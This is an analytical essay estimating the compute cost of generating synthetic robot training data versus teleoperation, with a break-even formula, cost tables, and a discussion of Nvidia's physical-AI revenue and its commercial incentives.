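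The table prices every chip at $1.80 to $4.40 per GPU-hour, based on two figures. Ai2's estimate of $2 to $5 per hour of simulated robot data works out to $1.75 to $4.40 per hour for an A100, and the reported cost of Nvidia's generated driving clips works out to about $1.80 per GPU-hour. Using the same range for every chip is crude because an H100 is much faster than an L40 and normally costs more to rent.

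| Step | Example | GPU-hours | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulating scripted demonstrations | MolmoBot, 5,704 hours of data | 6,500 | $12,000–$29,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, whole body | SONIC, 400 years of practice | 21,500 | $39,000–$95,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, assembly | AlphaNIST, 66 years of practice | 410 | $700–$1,800 |
| Generating video | GR00T N1, 827 hours | 105,000 | $189,000–$462,000 |
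| Training a policy | GR00T N1, pretraining | 50,000 | $90,000–$220,000 |
| Testing a policy | DreamDojo, 1,250 trials of 80 seconds | 26 | $50–$110 |

Each row covers a single run. Failed experiments and engineers' salaries cost extra, and may well cost more than the run itself.

Reinforcement learning is cheaper than its centuries of practice suggest, especially when the policy doesn't need camera images. AlphaNIST learned 20 assembly tasks in simulation for less than $2,000. The table omits filtering because *GR00T N1* gives no figure for it, but it was probably a small part of the total, because a multimodal model used only eight frames of each generated video to check whether the robot had followed the instruction.

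Testing policies in DreamDojo takes little computing, but people had to watch and score the videos. Comparing two policies on 50 tasks, with 1,250 trials of each policy per task, would take about 2,600 GPU-hours and cost $5,000 to $11,000. Watching all the videos at normal speed would take about 2,800 hours and cost $56,000 at $20 an hour. Running the trials on a real robot would take about 4,900 hours of an operator's time and cost $97,000. Most of the possible saving therefore depends on whether a computer can score the videos.

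A policy also uses computing power whenever the robot is working. GR00T N1 took 63.9 milliseconds on an L40 GPU to produce 16 actions. If each robot has its own chip and works 5,000 hours a year, ten robots use 50,000 chip-hours a year, as many as GR00T N1's pretraining used. However, the chips in robots are usually much less powerful than an H100.

### 127 GPU-hours for an hour of video

Generating video for GR00T N1 took twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining the model. Nvidia's researchers report about 105,000 L40 GPU-hours for about 827 hours of video:

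105,000 GPU-hours ÷ 827 hours ≈ 127 GPU-hours per hour of video

The paper also reports that one second of video took two minutes to generate, which gives 120 GPU-hours per hour of video. A third reported figure, about a day and a half on 3,600 GPUs, would be roughly 130,000 GPU-hours, or 157 per hour of video. The three figures agree well enough for an estimate of the compute required.

Teleoperation might have been cheaper. *MolmoB0T* uses a rate of 20 minutes of usable data per hour of work, taken from an earlier project with two-armed robots. At that rate, 827 hours of data would take about 2,500 hours of work, or $50,000 in wages at $20 an hour. The GPUs would cost about four to nine times as much at the prices in the table. An L40 may rent for less, but it would have to cost under 50 cents an hour to match the wages.

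That comparison leaves out the cost of the robots and the main attractions of generated video. One operator would need more than a year to record 827 hours, while Nvidia's computers took a day or two. The videos also showed many combinations of objects and places that nobody had set up. A company might reasonably pay extra for speed and variety, but saving money on people wasn't Nvidia's reason for using computing power in this case.

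Generation has since become much faster in some cases. DreamDojo's faster version runs at about real time on an H100, so an hour of video takes about 0.93 GPU-hours, less than a hundredth of GR00T N1's figure. Part of the improvement comes from using a faster chip. The models also do different jobs. DreamDojo predicts the results of actions it receives as input, while GR00T N1's video model had to work out how to do the task.

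Some newer systems still use a lot of computing power, however. Nvidia's Cosmos Data Factory needs about 1.5 GPU-hours for each labeled driving clip. If a clip lasts ten seconds, that comes to more than 500 GPU-hours per hour of footage.

Physics simulation costs much less. Ai2's demonstrations took 1.14 A100 GPU-hours per hour of data, or one to two cents each, including failed attempts that the software discarded. About half of the time went into moving the simulated robot and the rest into setting up scenes and choosing tasks, so better software could probably reduce the cost further. Each GPU produced an average of 260 successful demonstrations an hour, and 660 at its fastest.

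### When generated data is cheaper

An hour of generated data is cheaper than an hour of teleoperation if

(g × p) / (k × v) < w / u

On the left, g is the number of GPU-hours per generated hour, p is the price of a GPU-hour, k is the share of the data that passes the filter, and v is the value of a generated hour relative to a real one. If v is 0.25, a robot learns as much from four generated hours as from one real hour. On the right, w is the cost of an hour of teleoperation and u is the amount of usable data that hour produces.

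If w is $20 and u is one third, a usable teleoperated hour costs $60 in wages alone. Adding the costs of the robot, the building and the supervisors could easily triple that to $180. Both the $20 and the tripling are assumptions, not measured costs.

Earlier experiments provide rough values for k and v. For k, the filter for Nvidia's driving videos kept 97% of them, while DreamGen's video model followed the instruction in only 72% of its videos of new behavior. For v, MimicGen's policies learned about as much from 200 generated demonstrations as from 200 human ones, so v is about 1. In Ren and colleagues' driving experiment, 90,000 synthetic clips were worth about 20,000 real ones, so v is about 0.22.

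| Source of data | GPU-hours per hour of data | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ai2's scripted demonstrations | 1.14 | $2 | $23 |
| Video at DreamDojo's speed | 0.93 | $2 | $26 |
| GR00T N1's generated video | 127 | $236 | about $3,500 |
| Teleoperation | none | $60 | $180 |

The low estimates use the lowest GPU price and the best values of k and v, and the high estimates use the highest price and the worst values. For Ai2, k is 1 because the GPU-hours already include the failures.

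The number of GPU-hours affects cost most in this table. It differs by a factor of more than 100 between GR00T N1 and DreamDojo, while the GPU price varies by a factor of 2.4 and the share kept by a factor of 1.3. GR00T N1's video is more expensive than teleoperation even in the best case, and the other two methods are cheaper than teleoperation even in the worst case.

When an hour of data takes only about one GPU-hour to generate, the result depends almost entirely on v, the value of a simulated hour relative to a real one. At $2 to $5 per hour, Ai2's data is a better buy than teleoperation at $60 per hour if v is above roughly 3% to 8%. MolmoBot's data probably exceeds that threshold easily for picking things up. But v is zero for skills the simulator can't produce, and it can be negative, as when Ma and colleagues' robot succeeded slightly less often after they added randomly generated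 data to its real demonstrations.

The value of generated data also falls as a team makes more of it. MimicGen's policies, for example, gained very little beyond 1,000 demonstrations. If the next 4,000 were each worth 1% of a human demonstration, data that costs $2 an hour to generate would cost $200 for the equivalent of one hour of human demonstrations. A team deciding whether to rent more GPUs should therefore consider how much the next hour of data would add, which may be far less than the average.

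The formula leaves out the cost of setting up each task. Suppose a programmer earning $100 an hour needs a week to write a script and build the scenes. That costs $4,000, about the same as 67 usable hours of teleoperation at $60 each. Simulation is still cheaper for a skill that needs thousands of hours of practice. But Generalist's GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task after learning from human recordings, so writing a simulation to avoid that hour would make little sense for such a model.

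### How much Nvidia earns from physical AI

Robots are still a small part of Nvidia's business. Physical AI, which includes robots, cars and drones, brings the company about $10 billion a year, according to an August Wall Street Journal report summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That was about 3% of Nvidia's $303 billion in revenue over the previous four quarters.

Nvidia has grown since then, with revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calculates that revenue rose by almost $19.6 billion from the previous quarter, nearly twice what physical AI brings in over a year. Revenue for the latest four quarters totals about $362 billion.

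The newest figures don't show how much of this comes from robots. Nvidia now groups all its revenue from outside data centers into a category called Edge Computing, which brought in $8.2 billion, 42% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia (2026) defines the category as devices including PCs, game consoles, workstations and mobile network equipment as well as robots and cars. Our World in Data (2026) found that it equals the sum of Nvidia's old categories outside data centers, one of which was gaming.

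Edge Computing revenue also leaves out much of the computing in this strategy. It includes sales of Jetson computers that go inside robots, but sales of cloud servers that generate robot videos presumably count as Data Center revenue. As Blackwood notes, Nvidia doesn't separate training from inference within Data Center revenue, let alone report how much customers spend on simulation.

The $10 billion probably includes some data center chips. Nvidia's automotive sales were $592 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, when it still reported them separately. That is about $2.4 billion a year. The remaining $7.6 billion might include both robot computers and the servers that carmakers and robotaxi companies use for training. Parekh names Tesla and Waymo as customers. The share spent on making synthetic data could be quite small.

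Generating GR00T N1's video would cost at most $462,000 at the prices used here. Developers would have to repeat that job between 2,200 and 5,300 times to spend $1 billion on GPU rental. That money would go to cloud companies, which pay Nvidia only when they buy chips.

Huang expected physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade. That would be about $100 billion a year, less than Nvidia now earns in one quarter. Over the full ten years, it requires growth of about 26% a year, far slower than Nvidia as a whole is growing. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that management expects total revenue to grow by roughly 75% in the next fiscal year. Huang's resignation as chief executive was announced on 12 November, so the physical AI forecast no longer comes from the person running the company. It also covered robots, cars and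 drones together, and doesn't show how much simulation Huang expected customers to buy.

### What Nvidia gains if people believe the claim

Nvidia gives away many of its robot models, including GR00T and Cosmos, and sells the hardware that runs them. Developers can adapt the models on Nvidia GPUs and run the finished policy on a Jetson computer. Parekh compares this strategy to CUDA, the software that made Nvidia's chips easy to program and kept developers buying them. In 2026 Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers download open models.

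Cloud companies also benefit, because a robotics startup that wants a thousand GPUs for two days will usually rent them. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the companies already running Nvidia's newest systems. Nebius also takes part in Porsche's synthetic data project. If robot developers believe that "compute is data", these companies can rent out more GPUs and have a reason to buy more from Nvidia.

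Nvidia also invests in companies that might become its customers. Parekh lists Figure, Skild AI, Field AI and Neura Robotics among its investments. A partner's praise for Nvidia's tools is therefore weaker evidence than a test by a team with no financial interest in the result.

Nvidia stands to profit if computing power can replace robot data, but the claim can still be true. The strongest evidence that simulation can replace robot demonstrations comes from Ai2, a nonprofit. Nvidia's financial interest is a better reason to look for missing information, such as the number of GPUs it used to produce 780,000 demonstrations in 11 hours, than to reject its results.

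Nvidia's financial interest in simulation is limited because it also sells chips to companies that train robots on real data. Training on Dyna's million hours of human video takes a lot of computing, even though people recorded all of it. If developers choose real data over simulation, Nvidia will sell fewer servers for generating data but probably still plenty for training.

### Reasons demand could grow

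Generating robot training video could use far more computing power than it does now, because robots' success improves slowly as data is added. DreamGen's 240,000 demonstrations took about 81,000 GPU-hours. If success keeps rising logarithmically with the amount of data, as it did in DreamGen, the next step up will take a dataset ten times as large. Generating it would take about 810,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.5 million to $3.6 million. A company might be willing to pay that to make a robot reliable enough to sell.

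Reinforcement learning could increase demand for compute because each new policy usually has to be trained through its own trial and error. AlphaNIST improved greatly with more simulated robots, so developers have a good reason to use more. Demand will also rise if policies have to train on camera images, which SONIC's simulator didn't have to render.

Generating video more efficiently doesn't necessarily reduce total demand for compute. At DreamDojo's speed, the 105,000 GPU-hours that Nvidia used for GR00T N1 would produce about 113,000 hours of video instead of 827. That dataset would be huge by 2025 standards, but Nvidia has already trained GR00T 2 on 403,000 hours of human video. If developers want as much generated video as human video, they will use more GPU-hours than before, even though each hour of video takes less than a hundredth of the computing.

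### Reasons demand could stall

A robot company can adapt a published model instead of training its own from scratch. SONIC, for example, took 128 GPUs to train but only one to adapt to another humanoid. Cosmos 3 and the GR00T models can save customers computing time in the same way. Nvidia's open models therefore attract developers to its chips while reducing how many chips each developer needs, at least for training.

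Some skills also stop improving as compute increases. The walking controller OpenHomie gained nothing from training on more than eight GPUs, and once a robot walks well enough, its maker can copy the controller to every other robot for free. Given the pattern in DreamGen's results, a company might also stop adding compute once the next improvement costs more than it is worth.

Cheap recordings of people are probably the biggest threat to demand for simulation. At $20 per recorded hour, the data costs a third of the low estimate for teleoperation. That is still several times the price of Ai2's simulated data, but the recordings include cloth, liquids and thousands of tasks that nobody has to program. Models trained on such video, such as GR00T 2, also need few robot demonstrations for a new task, so there is less missing data for simulation to supply.

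Robots themselves could become the largest source of demand, since each one needs a computer such as Jetson Thor. A million working robots would need about a million of these computers, whether their policies were trained on simulation, human video or teleoperation.
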